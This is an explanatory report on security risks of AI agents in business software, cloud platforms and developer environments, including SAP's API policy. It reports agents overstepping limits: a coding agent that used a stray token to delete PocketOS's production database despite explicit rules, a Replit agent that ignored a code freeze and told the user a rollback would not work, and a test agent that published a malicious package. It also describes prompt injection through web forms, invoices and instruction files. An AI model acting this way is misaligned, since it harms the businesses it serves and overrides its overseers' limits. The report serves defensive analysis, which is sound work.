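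A company might give its procurement agent broad access to avoid friction. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. The procurement agent's influence grows while its permissions stay the same, so a yearly access review might miss the change.

An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that everyone considers low-risk. The tool may have almost no access of its own, but the agent trusts it, so the attacker can use it to send crafted requests that are carried out with the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Access to both contracts and payments is especially useful to a thief, who can change a contract so that a payment that would have looked wrong matches it.

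Each log entry is accurate, which delays detection. The log doesn't include the compromised tool's output that led to the approval. Without a record linking that output to the approval, an investigator who starts from the payment sees a trusted agent doing its usual work.

Dividing the work among several agents would reduce what the attacker gains from any one of them, but it can make errors harder to trace. In another of the agencies' scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents approve payments together. When an error occurs, the company cannot work out which agent caused it because each keeps only part of the record.

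The agencies recommend separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act, with clear boundaries and expiry dates for anything one agent delegates to another. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. The orchestrator example is a reason to be careful about relying on several agents, because if three agents read the same poisoned invoice, their approvals offer no more protection than one. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude approving payments.

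### Flaws in real products

Researchers have found serious flaws in agents that work in business applications, but the clearest cases come from related products rather than ERP systems themselves.

In October 2025, Costello reported another ServiceNow problem, more dangerous than the one he demonstrated with support tickets. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. ServiceNow had connected its older chatbot to its new agents using the same secret for every customer, and the connection matched people to their accounts by email address alone. An outsider could therefore act as any employee, including an administrator.

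Impersonating the administrator did not by itself give the outsider much. They could send a message in the administrator's name and hope that someone in IT support would fall for it, a risk AppOmni considered relatively minimal. But ServiceNow also shipped a sample agent that could create records in any table, which was far more access than a sample needed. Through that agent, the outsider could create a new account, make it an administrator and gain control of the whole system.

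ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts within a week of the report. It changed the credentials and disabled the agent, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The Hacker News reported in *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that when ServiceNow disclosed the details, it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. The GCVE vulnerability database classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, a category that applies to any kind of software.

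ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, which works with its CRM software. Noma Security reported the flaw in July 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.4, according to The Hacker News (2025). It affected companies that use Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns entries in a public web form into sales leads. An attacker could enter instructions in the form, and an agent that later processed the lead could send customer data to the attacker.

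This is an example of Willison's lethal trifecta in a sales department. Salesforce removed the external channel by restricting agents' output to trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

These findings show that an attacker can use a business agent's permissions, but none involved payment fraud or an ERP system. The 88% in ITPro's headline is the share of UK firms in ServiceNow's survey that reported an agent-related security incident of any kind in the past year, so it doesn't show that anyone has used an agent to commit payment fraud. ServiceNow also has a commercial interest in the subject.

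Attackers also have simpler ways into business systems. In July 2026 they began exploiting another ServiceNow flaw, an ordinary code injection flaw that let anyone run their own code on a company's system without a login or an agent. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* calls it an AI flaw only because the product is called the ServiceNow AI Platform.

*ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that ServiceNow learned of the flaw in early April and protected the systems it hosts the next day. Customers who run the software themselves got a patch on 13 July, and researchers confirmed the first attacks on 17 July. During those four days, installing the patch was more important for these customers than perfecting their agents' roles.

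## Should an ERP vendor decide which agents may connect?

A company can limit its agents through the roles it gives them in the ERP system. The vendor can limit them too, because it controls the APIs through which outside software reaches that system. In April 2026, SAP barred AI agents from its APIs unless they connect by a route it has endorsed.

SAP says the policy is needed for security, while critics see an attempt to tie customers to SAP's own AI products. Both views have some merit. Several of the rules would make agents safer whichever vendor imposed them, but security doesn't require customers to use SAP's agents.

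### What the policy prohibits

SAP's policy allows customers to use published APIs for the purposes described in the documentation, such as synchronising data and connecting other applications. Published APIs are those listed on SAP's API website or in its product documentation.

Clause 2.2.2 prohibits using SAP's APIs with autonomous or generative AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through the endorsed routes. It also prohibits large-scale copying of data. Another section forbids customers to get around the controls with proxies, gateways or custom code.

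The invoice agent falls under clause 2.2.2 because its model chooses which record to fetch next. The AI part of the clause would not apply to a conventional script that made the same calls in the same order with the same credential.

SAP explained in a presentation on the policy that customers can keep the interfaces they have built themselves. But if a customer's code calls SAP's own APIs, the policy covers those calls, so a company can't exempt its agent by wrapping an SAP API in its own interface.

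SAP is less consistent about unpublished APIs. The policy bars customers from using them without permission, but in the presentation SAP calls most of them unsupported, leaves the risk to the customer, and names only ODP-RFC as off limits.

An endorsed architecture is a technical design that SAP has approved for agents or for large data transfers. SAP refers customers to its Architecture Center, a website of reference designs, instead of listing these designs in the policy, so it can change what is allowed without changing the policy. Even SAP's own *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, which lets developers open their own applications to agents, does not qualify. SAP warns in the documentation that the adapter is not an endorsed route to its application APIs.

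### A ban in April, a block in June

Sources differ on when the policy began. Gartner's *SAP’s API Policy Introduces Challenges to Third-Party AI* (2026) describes a policy of 22 April that applied immediately, but SAP says it published the policy on 27 April. Gartner published its note on 24 April, so some version of the policy must have been public before SAP's date.

SAP released a patch for ODP-RFC on 9 June, the date often given for the start of enforcement. The patch blocks certain calls through that interface, but the clause on agents remained a contractual ban.

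A contractual ban only gives SAP grounds to act against a customer that breaks it, whereas a technical block makes a request fail no matter who sends it. SAP reserves the right to monitor API use and to throttle, suspend or end access, but it has told customers that it will talk to them first and that it does not block access automatically. The ban alone does not protect against a thief with a stolen token, who has no contract with SAP.

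It is also unclear whether the ban binds every customer. SAP made the policy part of its product documentation, and National Law Review's *SAP’s New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks* (2026) advises customers to check whether their contracts let SAP add obligations that way. DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, argues that the API website and the documentation are not clearly part of the contract, according to Dr. Web's *SAP API Policy*. The firm VASPP expects enforcement to come when contracts are renewed, according to SAPinsider's summary of its analysis.

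ODP-RFC is an internal SAP interface that some companies use to copy large amounts of data into outside systems. SAP gave customers a tool to check whether they depend on it, though a result showing no dependence is not conclusive. Customers that don't depend on it were to install the patch at once. The others can suspend the block until 31 December 2026 while they move to another method.

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned in May that a manufacturer copying SAP finance data into Microsoft's analytics platform through this interface would lose its connection on 9 June. The warning was too strong, because the manufacturer could use the opt-out or copy the same data in bulk through ODP over OData, a documented interface that the patch does not block. SAP had no plans to restrict that interface, according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview*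 (2026), which reports on a webinar that SAP held on 30 June.

### How an outside agent can connect

SAP would prefer outside agents to pass tasks over the A2A protocol to agents in Joule, its own AI product, instead of calling SAP's APIs themselves. For example, an accounts department's invoice agent, built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, might send SAP's Agent Gateway a request to check an invoice against its order and delivery. The gateway would control access and pass the task to a Joule agent, which would decide what SAP data it needed, carry out the steps and return the answer. The invoice agent's owner would not see which SAP calls the Joule agent had made.

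This route was not ready when SAP published the policy. In a June version of its reference designs, SAP said the Agent Gateway was not yet generally available. In late October, SAP announced that outside agents could call Joule agents through a "governed agent gateway". Days later, its chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said that the whole AI platform was generally available and that the gateway provided full interoperability (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*). SAP had also published an A2A agent card by November (Lane, 2026, *SAP Published An A2A Agent. Here Is How Oracle And Salesforce Compare*). Neither Herzig's remark nor an agent card proves that the gateway works in production, so a customer should test it before redesigning anything around it.

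With the MCP Gateway, an outside agent can use selected SAP operations without going through Joule. The gateway is part of Integration Suite, SAP's software for connecting applications, and works as follows:

1. The company chooses an API or integration it already runs and turns selected operations into tools on an MCP server.
2. It publishes the server in a developer hub, where developers can find it.
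3. The agent's owner registers the agent and subscribes to the server. The agent receives its own credential with a limited scope.
4. When the agent makes a tool call, the gateway authenticates it, applies rate limits and other traffic rules, and forwards the request to the system behind it.
5. The gateway logs the call, so administrators can see which agent used which tool.

The company could publish tools for reading orders, deliveries and invoices, but not the one that releases payments. The agent then could not release a payment through the gateway, even if an attacker had hidden instructions to do so in an invoice. If the agent found a stray token for the payment API, however, it could still bypass the gateway and release a payment directly.

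An agent's own credential doesn't carry the limits of the clerk using the agent. SAP requires MCP servers that companies run themselves to exchange the user's token for a new one that identifies the agent, keeps the user's identity and carries only the permissions the tool needs. The ERP system can then apply the clerk's limits and record which agent made the request.

The MCP Gateway has shipped, but some of the features in SAP's presentation were still plans. The rollout began on 30 June in the two higher-priced editions of Integration Suite, Enhanced and Premium. About 20 customers had tried it in beta, but none had gone live with the released version. SAP has also announced an Enterprise AI Gateway to manage AI traffic across a company, due in the first quarter of 2027 according to Mynavi News' *SAPジャパン、基幹業務向けAIエージェントの提供を開始* (2026).

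| Product or feature | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| MCP Gateway: tools built from existing APIs, agent registration, scoped credentials, rate limits, logs | Shipped from 30 June |
| MCP Gateway: adding external MCP servers, combining several APIs into one tool, more data sources | On the roadmap at mid-year |
| Agent Gateway for outside agents using A2A | Unavailable in June; described by SAP as working in October |
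| Enterprise AI Gateway | Planned for the first quarter of 2027 |

Customers can also run their own MCP server. In May, SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine (2026) that agents could connect only by using A2A through Joule. By the end of June, SAP was allowing other MCP servers at the customer's risk.

SAP's conditions for these servers include authentication on every connection, rate limits, logging and full compliance with the API policy. The last condition is circular, because the policy bans agents outside endorsed routes and the customer is trying to find out whether this route is endorsed. A cautious customer would get written confirmation from SAP that it is.

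### Why SAP wants control

SAP's first argument is that agents add load to its systems. An agent that lacks context often works by trial and error, so it makes many more calls. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, said at the June webinar that calls to some products grew so sharply that SAP had to throttle certain customers to keep them from slowing down others on the same platform.

SAP also worries about "shadow agents", which departments connect without telling those responsible for security. Its third argument concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a component that many companies build into their software. Momm mentioned that an incident involving LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to language models, had affected SAP itself. These risks are real, but the account of how serious they are comes from SAP, which sells the alternative it recommends.

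SAP has also given a reason that has little to do with security. In an article it sponsored on VentureBeat, SAP argued that an agent tracing a sales order through delivery, billing and the ledger takes in both the customer's transactions and the business model that SAP has built into its software over five decades. SAP has an understandable commercial interest in keeping that model from competitors, but doing so doesn't make a customer's payments safer.

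### Lock-in, price and unclear terms

Forrester's main objection is about cost. SAP let customers build agents in Joule Studio and run them for free until the end of 2026, and it set no cap on free A2A use. But as of May it had not published its prices for 2027. Customers would have to move their agents to SAP's routes before they knew the price, and by the time they did, leaving would mean rebuilding the connections.

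SAP's history makes the worry about price more credible. In 2017 a British judge ruled for SAP against the drinks company Diageo, whose staff had reached SAP data indirectly through Salesforce. SAP was seeking more than £54 million. Techzine adds that the Joule route makes customers pay for two models, because the outside agent's model interprets the task and then Joule's model does so again.

If an ERP vendor restricts which agents may connect, it would most hurt companies that already use other vendors' agents. A DSAG survey found that 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organisations had taken part, so the exact shares are unreliable.

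In a second note, *SAP’s API Policy Update Threatens ERP Composability and Third‑Party AI* (2026), Gartner warns that SAP's restriction to published APIs disrupts companies that combine SAP with specialised products from other vendors. It advises these companies to treat any dependence on an unpublished API as high-risk.

Clearer drafting could settle some of the dispute. Forrester points out that SAP has not set a threshold for "large-scale" extraction or committed to a deadline for publishing new APIs. The policy also contains no exemption for existing integrations. E3 Magazine reports that DSAG board member Stefan Nogly understands these to be unaffected but wants the policy to say so. SAP has offered similar reassurance in a separate FAQ, which it may update.

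### Which rules does security require?

Rate limits are easy to justify, but they should apply to every caller, because a badly written script can overload a system just as an agent can. Restricting agents to published APIs also has a security purpose, because it leaves fewer interfaces where they might find a weak authorisation check. The ban on workarounds is necessary because agents could otherwise use a proxy to avoid the limits.

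Agents also need registration, their own credentials and logs, but SAP doesn't have to provide them. By setting conditions for independent MCP servers, SAP acknowledges that another operator can provide them. A company may still prefer SAP's gateway because running one securely is hard, particularly while the MCP specification keeps changing.

The case for sending every outside agent through Joule is much weaker. SAP warns that agents writing directly to its APIs may create incorrect business transactions. A Joule agent with a narrow task could reduce that risk, but so could a fixed workflow. The invoice agent would call a single tool to open a payment dispute, and ordinary software would carry out the same steps each time.

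Going through Joule also adds a second model that reads outside text and acts with SAP permissions. If the gateway doesn't pass on the original user's limits, the Joule agent can become a confused deputy. A vendor's approval doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe from manipulation. In the findings by AppOmni and Noma Security, researchers manipulated agents that were part of ServiceNow's and Salesforce's own products.

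Two other parts of SAP's approach have no clear security purpose. The policy bans using the APIs for competitive analysis, and SAP asked customers to adopt its routes without telling them the 2027 prices. The ban on large-scale extraction is harder to judge, because bulk copying can overload a system or help a data thief. But customers have ordinary reasons to analyse their own records elsewhere, and SAP permits this by some routes.

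Salesforce and ServiceNow took a more open approach in the spring of 2026, according to Techzine. Salesforce announced Headless 360, which gives outside agents access to its data, workflows and actions through APIs and more than 60 new MCP tools. ServiceNow's Action Fabric opens the company's workflows and approval chains to any agent. In both, an outside agent can start a predefined action without the vendor's model having to interpret the task again.

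These product announcements show that a vendor can keep business rules and approvals inside its platform while letting customers choose the agent. They don't show that the open approach is safer, and a customer still has to check its contract for limits on volume, price and permitted use.

SAP could do the same without giving up control of its interfaces. It could turn its conditions for independent MCP servers into a fixed test, let any gateway that passes connect, and give notice before changing the requirements. It could still suspend an agent that overloaded a shared system or used someone else's credentials, whether the agent came from Microsoft, the customer or SAP itself.

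## What can go wrong when an agent can change cloud infrastructure?

A company can divide a payment in its ERP system into steps that need different permissions, but a single request to a cloud control plane can delete a database, open a private network to the internet or give an account more permissions. Granting permissions may be the most dangerous of these, because the account can then make calls that the provider would previously have refused.

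Like an ERP system, the control plane accepts any call that the credential allows. This suits automation, because nobody is there to confirm each step when a script replaces a hundred servers overnight. At Railway, a cloud hosting company, people who deleted a storage volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Until April 2026, the same deletion through the API took effect immediately, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of how a customer lost its database.

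### The PocketOS deletion

That customer was PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the story comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X while his data was still missing and he was talking to lawyers. Railway confirms that the agent found a token and used it to delete the volume, but its description of its tokens and backups differs from Crane's.

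The deletion happened in five steps, and a different control could have helped at each one:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. If Cursor had enforced a stop after credential errors, the problem would have gone back to a person.
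2. The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. A sandbox that hid the file would have kept the token out of its reach.
3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had covered only domains.
4. The agent sent one call, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds. A delay, or a confirmation that only a person could give, would have prevented the immediate loss.
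5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. Recent backups in a separate location, which the same token could not delete, would have let PocketOS restore nearly everything itself.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model can give a plausible explanation for an action even when something else led to it. This explanation at least fits the task the agent was working on.

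The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane had put explicit rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor had added its own. All of them reached the model as text, so nothing stopped a tool call that violated them. Crane argues that the API and the token system have to enforce such limits, and the incident supports his argument.

Crane is less reliable on Railway's tokens, all of which he says have full administrator rights. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but he admits that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. Even a narrower token for managing production domains might have been able to delete the production database, because none of the limits he lists restricts a project token to one kind of operation.

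The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Crane couldn't use those off-site copies himself, so he needed Railway's help.

### Dates, downtime and recovered data

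Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also lists 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", apparently counting from Crane's post rather than the deletion.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, both report a 30-hour outage. The number probably comes from Crane's post, where it is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup with large gaps. So the software may have been down for less than 30 hours, while the full data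 was missing for longer.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when he contacted Crane. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months, and the OECD summary mentions "significant data loss". Both descriptions match the situation before Sunday. Railway has since said PocketOS has all its data back, Crane has confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as "apparently in full".

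PocketOS's customers had a bad weekend despite the full recovery. When people arrived on Saturday to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Other Railway customers had good reason not to expect the same recovery. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The employee said the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard, so Railway knew about the difference before the PocketOS incident.

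Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) names the PocketOS incident as the reason. Scripts can keep sending the same calls, and the delay protects customers whether an agent or a person deletes the volume. Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, would have had ample time to undo the deletion. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices a deletion until the following week.

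Railway also wants agents to use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent with access to a stray token can still call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. He also says that Railway's own built-in agent submits destructive changes for review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo reports that this agent, when asked to look into a connection error, deleted the database's disk and set up an empty one. Nobody has independently confirmed this report.

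### Three other cases

The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had meant it to have. In other cases, agents caused damage with access they had been given.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding platform Replit when its agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent was working in development but could still change the production database, so the freeze evidently didn't block its commands. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

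Alexey Grigorev's loss in February 2026 is harder to blame on a lack of supervision, because he was watching the agent. He runs DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses, and was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure according to configuration files. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had left this file on his old computer.

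Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the new state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. When the agent proposed having Terraform delete everything it had created, he saw no reason to object. But the file now listed the production systems, so Terraform deleted them, including a database with two and a half years of course submissions.

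Approval failed here because Grigorev approved a command whose effect depended on a file he hadn't checked. A list of the exact resources the command would delete could have shown him the mistake. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone switches the protection off. As he points out, a user can do that by command, so it does little to stop an agent with permission to do the same.

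Grigorev blames himself for the incident. The agent had advised him to keep the two websites on separate infrastructure, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. AWS restored the database from a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, so the recovery is a poor example of a customer's backups working.

The Kiro case is more disputed. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

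Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Employees had also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

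The two accounts of what caused the December interruption are compatible. Amazon's statement does not mention Kiro or deny that an agent chose to delete the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent made that choice and its excessive permissions allowed it to act. A script with the same misconfigured role could also have deleted the environment, but only if someone had written that step. Amazon addressed the permissions by requiring a second engineer's review for production access.

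The question came up again in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. A briefing note for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Amazon has since said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't determine AI's role without the incident reports.

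| Incident | Access the agent used | Recovery | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Production database, reachable from development | Lemkin recovered the data himself | Separate development and production databases |
| AWS, December 2025 | Misconfigured role, according to Amazon | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Peer review for production access |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AWS access that Grigorev had given it | AWS restored a snapshot after 24 hours | The agent no longer runs commands |
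| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token from an unrelated file | Railway restored the data after about two days | 48-hour delay on API deletions |

Such losses have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and only part of the data could be recovered from backups, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software to prevent such damage, and the count doesn't show how often agents do the same work safely, but it suggests that the PocketOS incident was not a freak accident.

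### Acting through a stronger role

In the cloud, removing the permission to delete databases from an agent's role may not stop the agent from deleting them. The agent may be able to start something else that still has that permission.

Cloud services act under roles, as users do in an ERP system. An engineer who starts a server or a job can attach a role to it, and the code running there gets that role's permissions. Suppose a deployment agent can only start jobs, attach roles to them and read their output. The cloud account also has a maintenance role that can delete databases. If the agent tries to delete a database directly, the provider blocks the request. But the agent can start a job, attach the maintenance role and have the job's code delete the database.

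The provider checks that the agent may start the job with the maintenance role and later, in a separate check, that this role may delete the database. Both checks are correct. The log records the deletion under the maintenance role, so an investigator has to find out who started the job.

An agent's permissions therefore include those of every role it can use this way. If D(r) is the set of permissions that role r holds directly, its effective permissions are:

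E(r) = D(r) ∪ D(s₁) ∪ D(s₂) ∪ …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are all the roles that r can reach, directly or through another role. If the maintenance role can start a job with an administrator role attached, the agent can reach the administrator role in two steps. An analyst can trace these roles the same way as stray tokens, but the problem exists even if no token leaks.

The usual remedy is to let the agent attach only certain named roles. In AWS, the permission to attach a role is called PassRole, and an administrator can restrict it to one harmless role. But if a service already runs with a powerful role, an agent that is allowed to send code to that service can use that role's permissions without attaching anything.

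In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that default settings in two services of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, let users with few permissions take on the role of a service agent. A service agent is an account that Google manages so that its services can reach a customer's resources. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) warned that these accounts have privileges across the whole project. A company could therefore restrict an employee's own role carefully and still leave them a way to reach most of the project.

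### Default permissions on agent platforms

Cloud providers also sell platforms for running agents, and some of these platforms gave each new agent far more access than it needed. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The toolkit sets up an agent along with its memory, role and software image (a package containing its code and files). AWS promotes this as "Instant Setup" with a single command in the toolkit's documentation.

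The default role covered resources throughout the AWS account. An agent could download any other agent's image, start any other agent and send code to every code interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent with few permissions could use those of an interpreter with more. The agent could also read or alter any other agent's memory if it knew the memory's identifier, which was in the other agent's image.

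An attacker who took over one minor agent could therefore read another agent's conversations with its users, or plant false information for that agent to rely on later. A prompt injection that would normally affect one agent could affect every agent in the account.

Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. In response, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that customers should never use them in production. But the toolkit still shipped an overly permissive role in June 2026, according to *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026).

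A warning helps only customers who read it. The toolkit creates the agent's memory and image storage, so it has the names needed to limit the role to those resources. AWS could make this limit the default and let developers opt in to broader access.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar problem in Vertex AI. The researchers built and deployed an agent designed to reveal its own credentials, which belonged to a service agent. These credentials let them read all the data in the customer project's storage and download restricted software images belonging to Google. Google says that other controls prevent anyone from using the same access to change its production images.

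The credentials also had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit those scopes. The scopes alone didn't give the service agent access to anyone's mailbox, because it also needed permissions that Google does not grant by default. But if an administrator had later granted those permissions, the scopes would not have blocked access.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can reach. Google recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. It has also changed the deployment process since the test, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

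The researchers demonstrated these weaknesses in their own test environments and did not report that attackers had used them. Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for excessive permissions, but AWS itself confirmed that its default role was too broad. A company that narrows this role should also check its code interpreters, because an agent that can still send code to an interpreter with broad permissions keeps most of the access the company meant to remove.

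## What can go wrong when an agent works in a developer's environment?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on code when it found the cloud token. Developers' machines often hold credentials like that one, and code from those machines can end up on every customer's computer. A compromised coding agent can therefore do harm far beyond the company that uses it.

### From one laptop to every customer

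Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date error in booking software. The agent works through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Unless a sandbox restricts it, each command has the same access as the developer. The agent can read the code it needs, but also every other project on the disk and any cloud keys saved in configuration files. If the developer has logged in to GitHub from the command line, the agent can upload code under the developer's name. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns in *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* that some workstations also have connections to production systems.

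The agent can also install packages, ready-made code that other people publish. A package can often run code during installation, before anyone uses it. In October 2026, researchers found a malicious release of the software kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents' code in isolation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the isolation didn't help because developers install the kit directly on workstations and build servers, where the credentials are.

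After the agent fixes the date error, it saves the change on a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) and opens a pull request. Once a colleague merges the change into the main branch, the CI/CD pipeline publishes a release, using credentials that the developer may never see. Many customers' machines install the update automatically.

An attacker who controls the workstation could add a few lines to the fix and hope the reviewer misses them. They could also use the developer's login to change the pipeline, or steal a publishing credential and skip the review.

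In a case from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers went from a developer's machine to full administrator rights in the company's cloud in less than 72 hours. They started with a compromised package, whose malware used a language model tool on the machine to find interesting files. According to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*, the attackers then used a stolen GitHub token to get into the company's repositories. The cloud accepted requests from GitHub and issued temporary credentials for a role permissive enough to create an administrator. The attackers then copied data and destroyed systems.

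### Instructions hidden in a project

A coding agent reads a lot of text that nobody on the team wrote. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, or comment on one. The agent also reads dependency files (lists of the packages a project needs), the packages' documentation, and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. All this text enters the model's context alongside the developer's request, so an attacker can use any of it for prompt injection.

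Teams use instruction files to record how to build and test a project. These files are especially useful to an attacker because coding agents look for them and are meant to follow them. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file, left in a Downloads folder, that was designed to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

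Many coding agents ask the user before they run a risky command, but this depends on knowing which commands are risky. AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that Amazon Q Developer could run commands such as "find" and "grep" without asking. These normally search files, but "find" can also start other programs. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands.

A malicious project can also do harm without fooling the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software underneath Amazon Q's editor plugins that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically. AWS notes that the user first had to mark the project as trusted, but a developer who opens a project to work on it will usually do so, often before reading its files.

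A mistake in the text an agent reads can be enough to cause harm. During a test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions for a package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. One of those systems was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's systems. A rule that let the agent install packages but not publish them would have prevented this.

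### Tampered tools

An attacker can change an agent's own software instead of tricking the agent. In July 2025, someone added malicious code to the extension that connects Amazon Q Developer to the editor Visual Studio Code. The code reportedly included a prompt for the assistant to wipe data. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt*, though only some of them would have received the affected version.

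The attacker got in through a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the token's scope was too broad, which let the attacker commit code to the public repository. The next release included that code automatically. AWS replaced the token and released a clean version. It also found that the attacker's syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so customers were not harmed.

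The most important case of late 2026 began with records of what coding agents had done. On 29 October, the code editor Cursor offered a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in its marketplace for about 11 hours. Cursor reported in its *Security notice* that at most 5,000 users were affected. The copy installed a remote-login key and tried to open a lasting connection to the attacker.

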